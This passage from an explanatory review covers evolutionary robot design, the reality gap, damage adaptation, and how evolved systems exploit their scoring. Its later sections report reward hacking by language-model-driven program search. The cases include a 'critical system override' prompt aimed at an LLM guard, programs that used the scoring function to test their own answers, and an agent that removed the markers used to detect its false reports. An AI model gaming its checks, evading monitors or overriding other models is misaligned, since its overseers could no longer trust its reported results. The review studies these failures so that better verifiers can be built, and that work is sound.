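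Other methods try to propose better bodies in the first place. Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality*, train a generative model on good bodies, sample new ones from it, score each after training its controller with reinforcement learning, and update the model. They prove that under certain conditions the search eventually produces only optimal designs. But the proof covers only the search over bodies, so if controller training gives a body too low a score, the search will still use that score.

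Even accurate scores may not show how much a body depends on its controller, which matters to a builder. Zhang took two walking robots with almost identical scores, 10.58 and 10.60, and replaced their trained controllers with a simple wave of muscle contractions that used no sensors. One robot still scored 5.93, but the other scored only 2.12. With a different simple wave, the second robot did slightly better than the first, 2.06 against 1.66. Because a body can be less demanding for one kind of controller but not for another, Zhang recommends reporting the kind of controller with such scores.

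### Northwestern's legged metamachines

Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University used co-design to build robots that run outdoors. Each robot consists of identical modules that are simple robots themselves. A module has two rods joined by a sphere that contains a motor, a battery and a circuit board, and it can roll, turn and jump on its own. Connected modules can serve as legs, a spine or a tail, and the researchers call the combined robot a metamachine. Two modules can connect in 435 ways, and five in roughly $10^{11}$.

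The work appeared in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in March 2026. The algorithm "bred" new designs by combining and mutating earlier ones, according to Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026). Reuters' *AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage* also describes an evolutionary algorithm, and Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* refers to natural selection.

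The technical description is different. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, generated 500,000 random combinations of two to five modules and trained a network to compress each one into eight numbers. They then searched this eight-dimensional space by *Bayesian optimization*. This method fits a statistical model to the designs tested so far, and the model predicts the score of an untested design $z$ and how uncertain that prediction is. The next design to test is the one with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far:

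$$\text{EI}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, f(z) - f_{\text{best}})\big]$$

If the best score so far is 5, a design certain to score 5 has an expected improvement of 0. A design equally likely to score 1 or 7 has an expected improvement of 1, so the method tests the second design, even though its average score is 4.

For each design, the program tried 4,096 random starting poses and trained a controller from the best pose by reinforcement learning. The score was the average reward over the last tenth of training. This procedure involves no breeding. The manuscript of 27 February 2026, which has the same title as the journal article and came out a week before it, still describes Bayesian optimization. The press accounts are therefore best read as metaphor. An earlier version of the manuscript probably contributed to the confusion by calling the eight numbers a "latent genome" and referring to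 a fitness landscape.

The team built three of the designs, with three, four and five modules. People had restricted the search for the three-module design to tall, symmetrical poses with paired legs. On a flat surface, the physical robots ranked in the same order of speed as in simulation, which Lipson and Pollack's robots did not. Outdoors, the team filmed metamachines crossing sand, mud, grass, gravel, tree roots, leaves and bricks. The controllers used only internal sensors for balance and joint position. They ran on a separate computer connected by WiFi, although the modules have enough processing power to run them.

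The damage tests used a different robot, a five-module quadruped designed by people. The eight-number code couldn't represent it properly and reconstructed it with a longer spine and only one hind leg. The researchers trained separate controllers in simulation for the intact robot and for several amputations, then trained a single controller on recordings of all of them. This controller received no information about which modules were missing. The physical robot travelled farther with it than with the original controller after losing one hind leg, both hind legs, or everything except one module. This resilience came from the modular hardware and the training, so it isn't evidence for automatic body design.

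### Gradients and language models as designers

David Matthews and colleagues, including Kriegman, had used gradients to design a body in *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023). They wrote a simulator that is differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how a small change to the body would affect the distance traveled. If $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$ and $L$ is the final score, the chain rule adds up the effects of the body $b$ over the whole run:

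$$\frac{dL}{db} = \sum_t \frac{dL}{ds_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial b}$$

As in network training, the program can then use one simulation to compute how to improve every part of the body at once. It started from a random lump without legs and produced a legged walker within seconds on an ordinary computer, after about ten revisions. The team molded the design in silicone and powered it with air. Popular Science's *AI design for a ‘walking’ robot is a squishy purple glob* reports that the robot walked at half its body length per second.

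Gradients can't add a neuron, but they could produce legs here because the program can remove soft material a little at a time. Metamachine modules can only be attached whole. Gradual changes to the body also disturb the controller less than sudden ones, which should reduce the problem that Cheney and colleagues found. But Matthews and colleagues were designing for a very simple controller, and Feng and colleagues object that this biases the search towards bodies that suit that controller. The resulting robot walks on flat ground, which is much easier than running over rough terrain.

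Researchers have recently begun using language models to propose robot bodies. In *LASeR* (2025), Junru Song and colleagues show a language model some high-scoring bodies from Evolution Gym, written as grids of numbers, and ask for new ones. If a proposal is too similar to earlier designs, the program asks the model to revise it. Reinforcement learning still trains a controller for every body, so the program saves computation only if it needs to test fewer bodies. In *RoboMoRe* (2025), the language model also writes the reward used to train the controller, because a body that would move better by jumping can score poorly under a reward suited to walking.

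## Do evolved designs work outside the simulator?

Nearly all the robots in the previous section got their scores in a simulator, and the ones that people built didn't always perform as well. Two of Lipson and Pollack's three printed robots, for example, travelled much shorter distances than they had in simulation. This loss of performance is called the *reality gap*.

As Jakobi (1997) explains in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, a simulator leaves out most of the world and models the rest inaccurately. Selection makes this worse, because a candidate can get a high score either by being good or by benefiting from an error. Suppose the simulated score is the true score plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A candidate picked at random has no error on average. But the best of 100 candidates will typically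 score about 3.5 above the mean, and only half of that lead, about 1.8, is real. In general, the share of the lead that survives on a physical robot is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the spread of the true scores and $\sigma_E$ the spread of the errors. This calculation covers a single round of selection. Over many generations, evolution can also produce candidates that depend more and more heavily on the same error.

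### Evolution on a physical robot

One way around the problem is to do without the simulator. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved controllers on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 mm across with six infrared proximity sensors at the front and two at the back. It drove around a looped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. A nearby workstation ran the genetic algorithm and the neural networks, and a light overhead cable connected it to the robot. The fitness function was

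$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i),$$

where $V$ is the average speed of the wheels, $\Delta v$ is the difference between their speeds, and $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the factors multiply, a robot scores close to zero if it stands still, spins on the spot or stays pressed against a wall. The robot's own sensors supplied all three quantities, so nobody had to watch it.

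Each of the 80 networks in a generation drove the robot for 24 seconds. The wheels then turned at random speeds for 5 seconds, so that the next network wouldn't start exactly where the last one had stopped. Each generation took about 39 minutes, or about 65 hours for 100 generations.

By about generation 50 the best networks drove smooth laps without touching the walls. After that only their speed improved, leveling off at 48 mm per second, although the robot could reach 80. The network received new sensor readings only every 300 milliseconds, and at full speed the robot would have traveled 24 mm between readings, a long way in such a narrow corridor. The round robot could drive equally well in both directions, but in every run the networks evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front. The best networks also worked with unfamiliar objects, in full sunlight and on other Khepera robots.

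Floreano and Mondada describe the experimenter's role as small, limited to setting the survival criterion and the network's overall structure. They had also chosen a robot that could crash into walls for weeks without breaking. In a follow-up, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, they again evolved the controller entirely on the physical robot, and the robot learned to find a battery charger and return to it periodically.

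But 65 hours is a long time for a behavior this simple. Jakobi later evolved a more difficult one, which required memory. He calculated that evolving it on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months of continuous driving, which few robots would survive.

### Noise, and how much of it

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex tested whether adding random noise to a simulator helps evolved controllers work on a real robot, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They built a simulation of the Khepera from measurements of its sensors and motors. In it they evolved controllers to avoid obstacles or find a lamp, using no noise, the amount measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. After five runs in each condition, they loaded the controllers onto the robot and judged by eye how well its behavior matched the simulation, on a scale up to 10.

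| Noise in the simulator | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, finding the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These scores are subjective and come from a small number of runs, but the failures show how each wrong setting causes problems. One controller evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees every time, which took it around the simulated arena indefinitely. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this path and ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

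Too much noise in the simulator caused a stranger failure. One lamp-seeking network used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too weak to trigger the network. In the simulator, the doubled noise sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold and drove the robot forward. The real robot had less noise and mostly jittered on the spot.

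Jakobi concluded that random noise does not help if it always takes the same form, because evolution can then rely on it like any other feature of the simulator. In 1997 he therefore proposed changing the simulator *between* trials. The designer lists the few interactions that the task needs and models them roughly. These vary a little from trial to trial, so that a controller has to tolerate inaccuracy. Everything else in the simulator varies so much that a controller that depends on it will fail some of its trials. Averaging the score over several trials then favors controllers that use only the listed interactions.

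He called the result a *minimal simulation*, and it can be very crude. In his main test, the Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator imitated the junction with two endless corridors. After the robot had driven some distance down one, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the other, so that it faced a wall with open space to either side. The main difference from a real junction was the wall behind the robot, so the program gave the sensor readings from that wall arbitrary values. Between trials, the program also varied the corridors' lengths and widths, the sensors' response, and a slight pull to one side in the wheels.

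The simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers, and a run lasted about four hours. Jakobi loaded an evolved network onto the robot and tested it 60 times in corridors of three widths. The robot turned the right way every time, even though the narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide and the simulated ones had never been narrower than 13 cm.

The method has drawbacks, as Jakobi acknowledges. A controller can't use any feature of the world that the designer didn't think to include. If there is too much variation, evolution fails to produce a controller that can cope with all of it. The necessary interactions also become harder to list as the task gets more complicated, and hardly anyone could list them with confidence for a robot with many legs on loose ground.

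### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux argue that performance in simulation often conflicts with performance in reality, because the highest simulated scores come from behaviors that the simulator models badly. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes their remedy, which is to make the algorithm account for the simulator's limits. Each candidate gets two scores, one for its fitness in simulation and one for its *transferability*, an estimate of how closely the simulation matches what the real robot would do.

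The program tests only a few candidates on the real robot, since the purpose of simulation is to avoid such tests. It measures how much their real behavior differs from the simulated one, and fits a statistical model that predicts this difference for other candidates from a description of their behavior. If a simulated robot moves fastest by sliding its feet but the real one gets stuck, that single test leads the model to lower the estimated transferability of all sliding gaits, and selection shifts towards gaits that lift the feet. Selection keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both speed and estimated transferability, and the experimenter can then pick one that is fast and transfers well.

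In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), the same group reports that about ten tests on the physical robot were enough to find good controllers for both a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2014) combined this approach with a form of novelty search. With a few dozen short tests, a six-legged robot acquired a collection of gaits that together took it to every point within its reach.

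The transferability approach steers the search away from regions where the simulator is wrong, but it doesn't correct the simulator. It therefore can't find a behavior that works in reality but fails in simulation.

### Randomized simulation

Jakobi's idea returned in the 2010s under the name *domain randomization*, with far more computing power and mostly with reinforcement learning. Researchers vary as many aspects of the simulator as they can, such as friction, masses, delays and lighting, instead of working out which ones matter. A controller that works in all these simulated worlds has a good chance of working in the real one.

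OpenAI used this method in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training started in a single simulated world, and the training program widened the range of each physical quantity whenever the network performed well enough in the current range. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust during a trial to how the hand and cube behaved. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the network only moved the fingers. On the physical hand, the network succeeded in 60% of attempts with cubes that needed 15 face rotations and in 20% with the hardest scrambles.

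Randomization replaces some of the designer's judgment with computation, but people still choose which quantities to vary, and a simulator can't vary an effect it doesn't model.

### A robot that works out its own shape

These remedies assume that the robot stays as it was in the simulator. If it loses a leg, even a perfect simulation of the intact robot no longer matches it.

In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson let a robot revise the simulation of its own body. The robot had four legs with eight motorized joints, and its program had information about the parts but not about how they fitted together. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how far its body tilted. The program then searched for 15 different models of the body that could explain the reading. Next, it looked for the movement for which the models'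 predictions differed most, since the outcome would rule out the most models. The robot carried out that movement, and the program revised the models.

After 16 movements, the program used the best model to search for a gait in simulation, and the physical robot then used that gait. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's readings no longer fitted the model. The program searched for a new model and then for a gait that suited the damaged body.

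People supplied the list of parts and the physics. The approach also needs a roughly correct diagnosis before it can search for a gait.

### A stored map of gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that adapts to damage without diagnosing what has broken. It tries other ways of walking until one works, guided by a map that it received before the damage. The researchers call this procedure Intelligent Trial and Error. The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define a gait.

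1. Before deployment, MAP-Elites fills a grid with gaits for a simulated, undamaged robot. The grid has one dimension per leg, which is the share of the time that leg touches the ground. With five values for each leg there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, and each cell keeps the fastest gait of its kind. The search tries 40 million gaits, takes about two weeks on one computer, and fills around 13,000 cells.
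2. The robot treats each stored speed as an uncertain prediction, since it has not yet tried any of the gaits in reality.
3. When its performance drops, the robot picks a gait with a high predicted speed, giving some extra credit to gaits whose speed is very uncertain.
4. It walks with this gait for a few seconds and estimates its speed with an onboard camera.
5. It corrects the prediction for the gait it has just tried, and also those for similar gaits.
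6. It stops if the measured speed is more than 90% of the best speed that it now predicts for any gait in the map. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

Step 5 is what makes the search fast. After a single test, if measurement noise is small enough to ignore, the new prediction for a gait $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x, \chi)\,\big[\,p - P(\chi)\,\big].$$

Here $P$ is the speed stored in the map, $\chi$ is the gait that the robot tried, and $p$ is the speed it measured. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 as gaits differ more. Suppose the map predicts 0.32 m/s for a gait that puts a lot of weight on the middle left leg. That leg is missing, so the robot reaches only 0.05 m/s, 0.27 less than predicted. The predicted speed of a similar gait, with $k=0.8$ and a stored speed of 0.30, then drops to 0.084. A very different gait with $k=0.1$ and a stored speed of 0.25 drops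 only to 0.223, so it becomes the better choice. The robot has ruled out similar gaits after one bad trial, although it has no information about which leg is missing.

If the robot then measures 0.21 for the different gait, and no prediction in the map is above 0.23, it stops, because 0.21 is more than 90% of 0.23 (0.207).

Cully and colleagues ran the procedure 40 times in each of six conditions and compared the resulting gaits with a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time.

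| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After adaptation, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 trials. The slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds, a little longer than the "less than two minutes" given in the paper's abstract. A robotic arm tested with 14 kinds of joint damage usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

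The map was essential, because the same kind of statistical search found no working gait when the researchers applied it directly to the 36 numbers. The choice of grid mattered much less. Six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63 gave similar results, which is surprising given how strongly the choice of descriptor affected novelty search in mazes.

The method needs the map to contain a gait that still works. This is likely for a six-legged robot, which can walk in thousands of ways, but much less likely for a simpler robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) makes the same point about a later method, reset-free trial and error. This later method also starts from a MAP-Elites map, but it plans a sequence of actions from wherever the robot is, so nobody has to carry the robot back to the start between trials.

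### Machines that assemble machines

People built the robots in all these experiments, but for *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida had a robotic arm build and test every candidate. The genome listed which cubes to use, where to attach each one, and how its motor should move. The arm hot-glued together between one and five cubes, some with motors, and placed the result on a test surface, where a camera measured how fast it moved.

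Each candidate took about ten minutes. The researchers ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, for a total of 500 robots. The fastest robots in the last generation were about twice as fast as the fastest in the first. The experiments used no simulator, so there was no reality gap. But evolution on physical hardware is slow, and 500 candidates is fewer than Floreano and Mondada tested in seven generations.

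People had designed and programmed the arm, made the motorized cubes, and chosen the genome and the score. The designs were also far simpler than the machine that built them. None could pick up a cube, so the arm stayed the same throughout and the ability to build did not evolve.

In *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017), Milan Jelisavcic and colleagues in Amsterdam describe a program that combined the genomes of two robots to specify a third. A 3D printer made the new robot's plastic parts, and people assembled it by hand.

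The *Autonomous Robot Evolution* project, run by British and Dutch universities from 2018, set out to automate that assembly. In its Robot Fabricator, a 3D printer makes a body frame in the shape the genome specifies. A robotic arm then attaches "organs", such as wheels, legs, sensors and a unit containing the computer, which people have made and stocked in the fabricator. The new robot would then learn to use its body in a training area before its fitness was evaluated, because its controller might not suit its new body. The project intended simulated and physical robots to evolve side by side and share genomes, but most of the evolution it reported took place in simulation.

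Automatic assembly restricted what could evolve. In *Practical Hardware for Evolvable Robots* (2023), Mike Angus and colleagues from the project explain that many bodies that work in a simulator can't be built, for instance because the assembly arm can't reach the place where an organ belongs. Discarding or repairing the genomes for these bodies reduced the variety of the population, and the variations that remained were often not the useful ones. An evolved design can therefore fail outside the simulator because it can't be built, as well as because the robot moves differently than it did in simulation.

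Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University had robots add parts to themselves in *Robot Metabolism* (2025). Their basic part is a bar that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at both ends. Single bars crawled across the floor and joined into triangles and stars, which then folded into three-dimensional shapes. A tetrahedron picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it at least 66% faster downhill. The robots could also drop a dead bar and replace it. "Metabolism" here means reusing finished parts. People made the bars, including their motors and batteries, worked out the movements that joined them, and arranged the surroundings so that the joins would succeed. They did not use an evolutionary algorithm to choose the shapes.

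For the legged metamachines of 2026, by contrast, a search algorithm chose the designs and people assembled the modules.

### Robots made of frog cells

Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues used living material in *A Scalable Pipeline for Designing Reconfigurable Organisms* (2020). An evolutionary algorithm arranged simulated blocks of passive tissue and contracting heart muscle into bodies less than a millimeter wide, and selected those that moved farthest. The program then randomly disturbed the timing of the winners' muscle contractions and kept only the designs that still moved, again using random variation to filter out designs that depended on details of the simulator.

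Blackiston then built the chosen designs by hand. He took cells from embryos of the African clawed frog *Xenopus laevis*, let them stick together, and shaped the clumps under a microscope with fine forceps and a heated wire. Some of these *xenobots* moved across the dish roughly as the simulation had predicted. They lived about a week on the energy stored in their cells.

In *Kinematic Self-Replication in Reconfigurable Organisms* (2021), the same group reported that xenobots could make others. These xenobots had no muscle and swam with cilia, the tiny hairs on the surface of frog skin. The researchers put a dozen of them in a dish of loose stem cells. The xenobots pushed the cells into piles, and over about five days the larger piles grew cilia and began to swim too. Spherical parents usually produced one generation of offspring, and occasionally two. An evolutionary algorithm then searched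 in simulation for a parent shape that would produce more generations. It found a C shape, which gathers cells in its opening. When Blackiston carved parents in this shape, the process continued for up to four generations.

People prepared the loose cells, carved the first parents, and moved each generation of offspring to a dish with fresh cells. The piles of cells developed into swimmers on their own. The offspring grew into rough spheres whatever their parents looked like, so they did not inherit the C shape. Without inherited differences in shape, selection among the offspring could not have improved the design, and the evolution took place entirely in the computer.

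## Why do evolved systems exploit the way they are scored?

The wall-avoiding robot in the first section could score 720 by spinning in full circles, because its fitness function counted the degrees it turned and set no limit. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, when a candidate scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Controllers that depend on a simulator's errors are one example. Testing on a physical robot removes those errors, but the score can still measure the wrong thing.

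An evolutionary algorithm finds loopholes in its scoring because it selects candidates by their measured score, however they achieved it, and the designer's purpose affects the search only through that score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adds that a loophole is often simpler than the intended solution. For instance, a creature only has to be tall to fall over at speed, but it needs coordinated limb movements to walk. Mutation will usually produce the tall creature first, and its high score then makes it a parent.

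### What researchers wanted and what evolved

Lehman and colleagues published 32 anecdotes about surprising results, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted about their own work. A collection of the best stories can't show how often such surprises happen, but Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind in the field is probably a gap between what people meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

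Karl Sims wanted to evolve creatures that walked, so he scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid bodies evolved that toppled over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, selects candidates by the number of tests they pass. In one evaluation, it had to repair a faulty sorting program using tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the scoring code compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received a perfect score.

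In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier, and the score rewarded low mechanical stress. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once because they exploited a bug in the simulator. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

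A fourth experiment was meant to evolve networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are food and which are poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its last response each time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

Some surprises of this kind are useful. The damaged six-legged robot of the previous section chose from a map of gaits, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. The researchers expected no gait to fill the cell where the feet never touch the ground, but MAP-Elites found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Like the empty list, this gait satisfied the score as literally defined, but here the researchers were happy with the result.

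### Thompson's circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, a paper for a 1996 conference, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit directly on a physical chip rather than in a simulator. Thompson used a corner of 10 × 10 cells on a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. A genome of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and how it connected to its four neighbors.

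The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no clock, which would have made it easy to time the input. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods about a hundred thousand times longer than that, which many people thought impossible.

For each of the 50 genomes in a generation, the equipment configured the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage during each burst. Fitness was

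$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|,$$

where $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by less than 1%, but the difference was essential. With equal constants, a circuit that simply passed its input to its output got a small positive score from a quirk of the measurement, and evolution could not get past these useless circuits. Thompson chose the constants so that they would score zero.

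The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220 the best circuit mostly copied its input. The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The whole run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming performance, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he fixed their values. He suggested that they influenced their neighbors through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant its cells to act as on-off switches, but the evolved circuit relied on physical behavior of the transistors beyond switching.

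Thompson's measurements show that the circuit tolerated some change in conditions. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that had occurred during evolution, although Lehman and colleagues retell the result as if it worked only at the laboratory's exact temperature. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. When he loaded the design onto a different corner of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another genome from the same population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

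Thompson had wanted evolution to use the chip's physics freely, so by his own standard this was a success. A manufacturer would want a design that works on every chip of the same type, but his fitness function did not test for that. To fix this, Thompson proposed scoring each genome on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Jakobi's minimal simulations also vary whatever a design should not depend on.

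### How selection inflates an imperfect score

A winning score tends to be too high even when nothing in the scoring can be exploited. If true quality and measurement error follow independent bell curves of the same width, then on average only half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, as with the simulated robots in the previous section. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the top scorer among 10 candidates has an expected score of 2.2 and an expected quality of 1.1. Among 1,000 candidates, these rise to 4.6 and 2.3. A larger search finds better candidates, but their scores also overstate their quality by more, 2.3 instead of 1.1.

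*Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a search in which a language model supplied part of each program's score. When the model scored the same program repeatedly, the results covered the entire possible range. Programs with lucky scores interfered with the search if this part had a large weight, but bad programs weren't penalized enough if the weight was small.

An exploit is worse than a random error because it can raise a candidate's score while lowering its true quality. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it a score of 10 and a true quality of −3. It will probably outscore every candidate without the flaw, so the winner's quality depends on whether the search has found a candidate with the flaw.

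| Candidates tested | Winner's quality, random errors only | Chance that an exploit is present | Winner's average quality, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −1.1 |

A bigger search improves the result up to some size, then makes it worse even as the winning score keeps rising. Averaging several trials reduces random error, as it did for the two-legged walker in the first section, but it doesn't help against an exploit that works every time. Offspring can also inherit the exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread the exploit through the population.

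### Weak verifiers in evolved code

Since 2025, many such reports have come from systems like AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes the mutations of a computer program. The user supplies the fitness function, often called the *verifier*. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was verifiers that checked a condition only at selected points. For example, a verifier might test whether a function is never negative by evaluating it only at whole numbers. The function $-\sin^2(\pi x)$ would pass because it is zero at every whole number, but it is negative everywhere else.

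Another cause was the use of cheap language models inside the test. In one game, the evolved program had to identify a hidden function by questioning a language model that had been told not to reveal it. Certain phrasings made the model repeat the function in its reply, and the best programs got better at provoking this. Georgiev and colleagues restricted the model to yes-or-no answers, which stopped the leak, though many of the answers were still wrong.

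In a second game, language models played three guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should win the top prize every time, but they averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood them. After many rewordings, the winning program announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110. The score undervalued the correct solution, and this error also pushed the search towards an exploit. AlphaEvolve's language model had openly proposed attacking the simulation instead of solving the puzzle, which a random mutation can't do.

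But an exploit can also begin as a programming mistake. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules to shrink the memory that a language model uses for text it has already processed. Each rule had to choose a limited number of items to keep. Two of the first four runs produced rules that kept everything, because a line of code was missing the final instruction to shorten the list of items. The verifier never checked its length, so the rules received a top score.

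Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The paper describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but doesn't count the cases. One evolved program, for example, defined a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length". Before each run, a language model checked the set-up for known loopholes and caught common ones, but new ones still often emerged during the search.

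A verifier can be much safer if its errors only ever lower the score. Georgiev and colleagues built one for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the verifier counted only the small cells of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. It certified a volume of at least 1.81. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reran the unmodified code and got 1.818 with the strict settings, but only 1.770 when the path was checked in coarser steps. Because the coarser check lowered the score, the search could not gain by exploiting it. The quality of a walking gait can hardly be scored with this kind of guarantee.

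### Are exploits easy to notice and repair?

The examples so far suggest that exploits are often easy to detect or fix. Randomizing the order of food and poison took little effort. The memory-saving rules were easy to spot because they scored 95.6, exactly the score without any compression. Exploits can also reveal bugs, and Feldt went on to propose evolution as a way of testing software.

Repairs work less well when the score leaves out many things that an expert takes for granted. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the new arrangements violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Peter Krcah first scored jumping by the greatest height reached by a creature's center of gravity, which also rewarded tall towers that stood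 still. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole that fell over and swung its foot into the air. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) reports similar trouble with solar panels, including tiers that floated without support. The researchers made inspection and repair a regular part of the search.

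Someone also has to notice the exploit. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a search for cloud-computing schedulers in which researchers inspected programs by hand and found that some had located the scoring function in the running software and used it to test their own answers. Genuine programs scored up to about 0.01 and the exploiting ones usually scored more than 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. That filter would also remove a genuine program that scored above the cutoff, and it would miss an exploit that scored below it.

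*Effective Harness Engineering* describes an automatic alternative, where a second language-model agent reads each high-scoring program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This helps, but a large search can still produce exploits that the agent misses. If the agent catches 90% of the exploits in the example above, one candidate in 10,000 is still an undetected exploit, and a search of 10,000 candidates again has a 63% chance of including at least one. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, an AlphaEvolve run can generate many tens of thousands of programs.

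Repair is hardest when the check itself becomes part of what evolution adapts to. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. After a while, replication rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These simple programs had no aims, misaligned or otherwise. His test removed the fast organisms that it could recognize, so those that looked slow during the test inherited the population. (Agents that rewrite their own code can interfere with a check more directly, and one produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that its developers used to detect false reports.)

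Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism as soon as it was about to outpace its ancestors.

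## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

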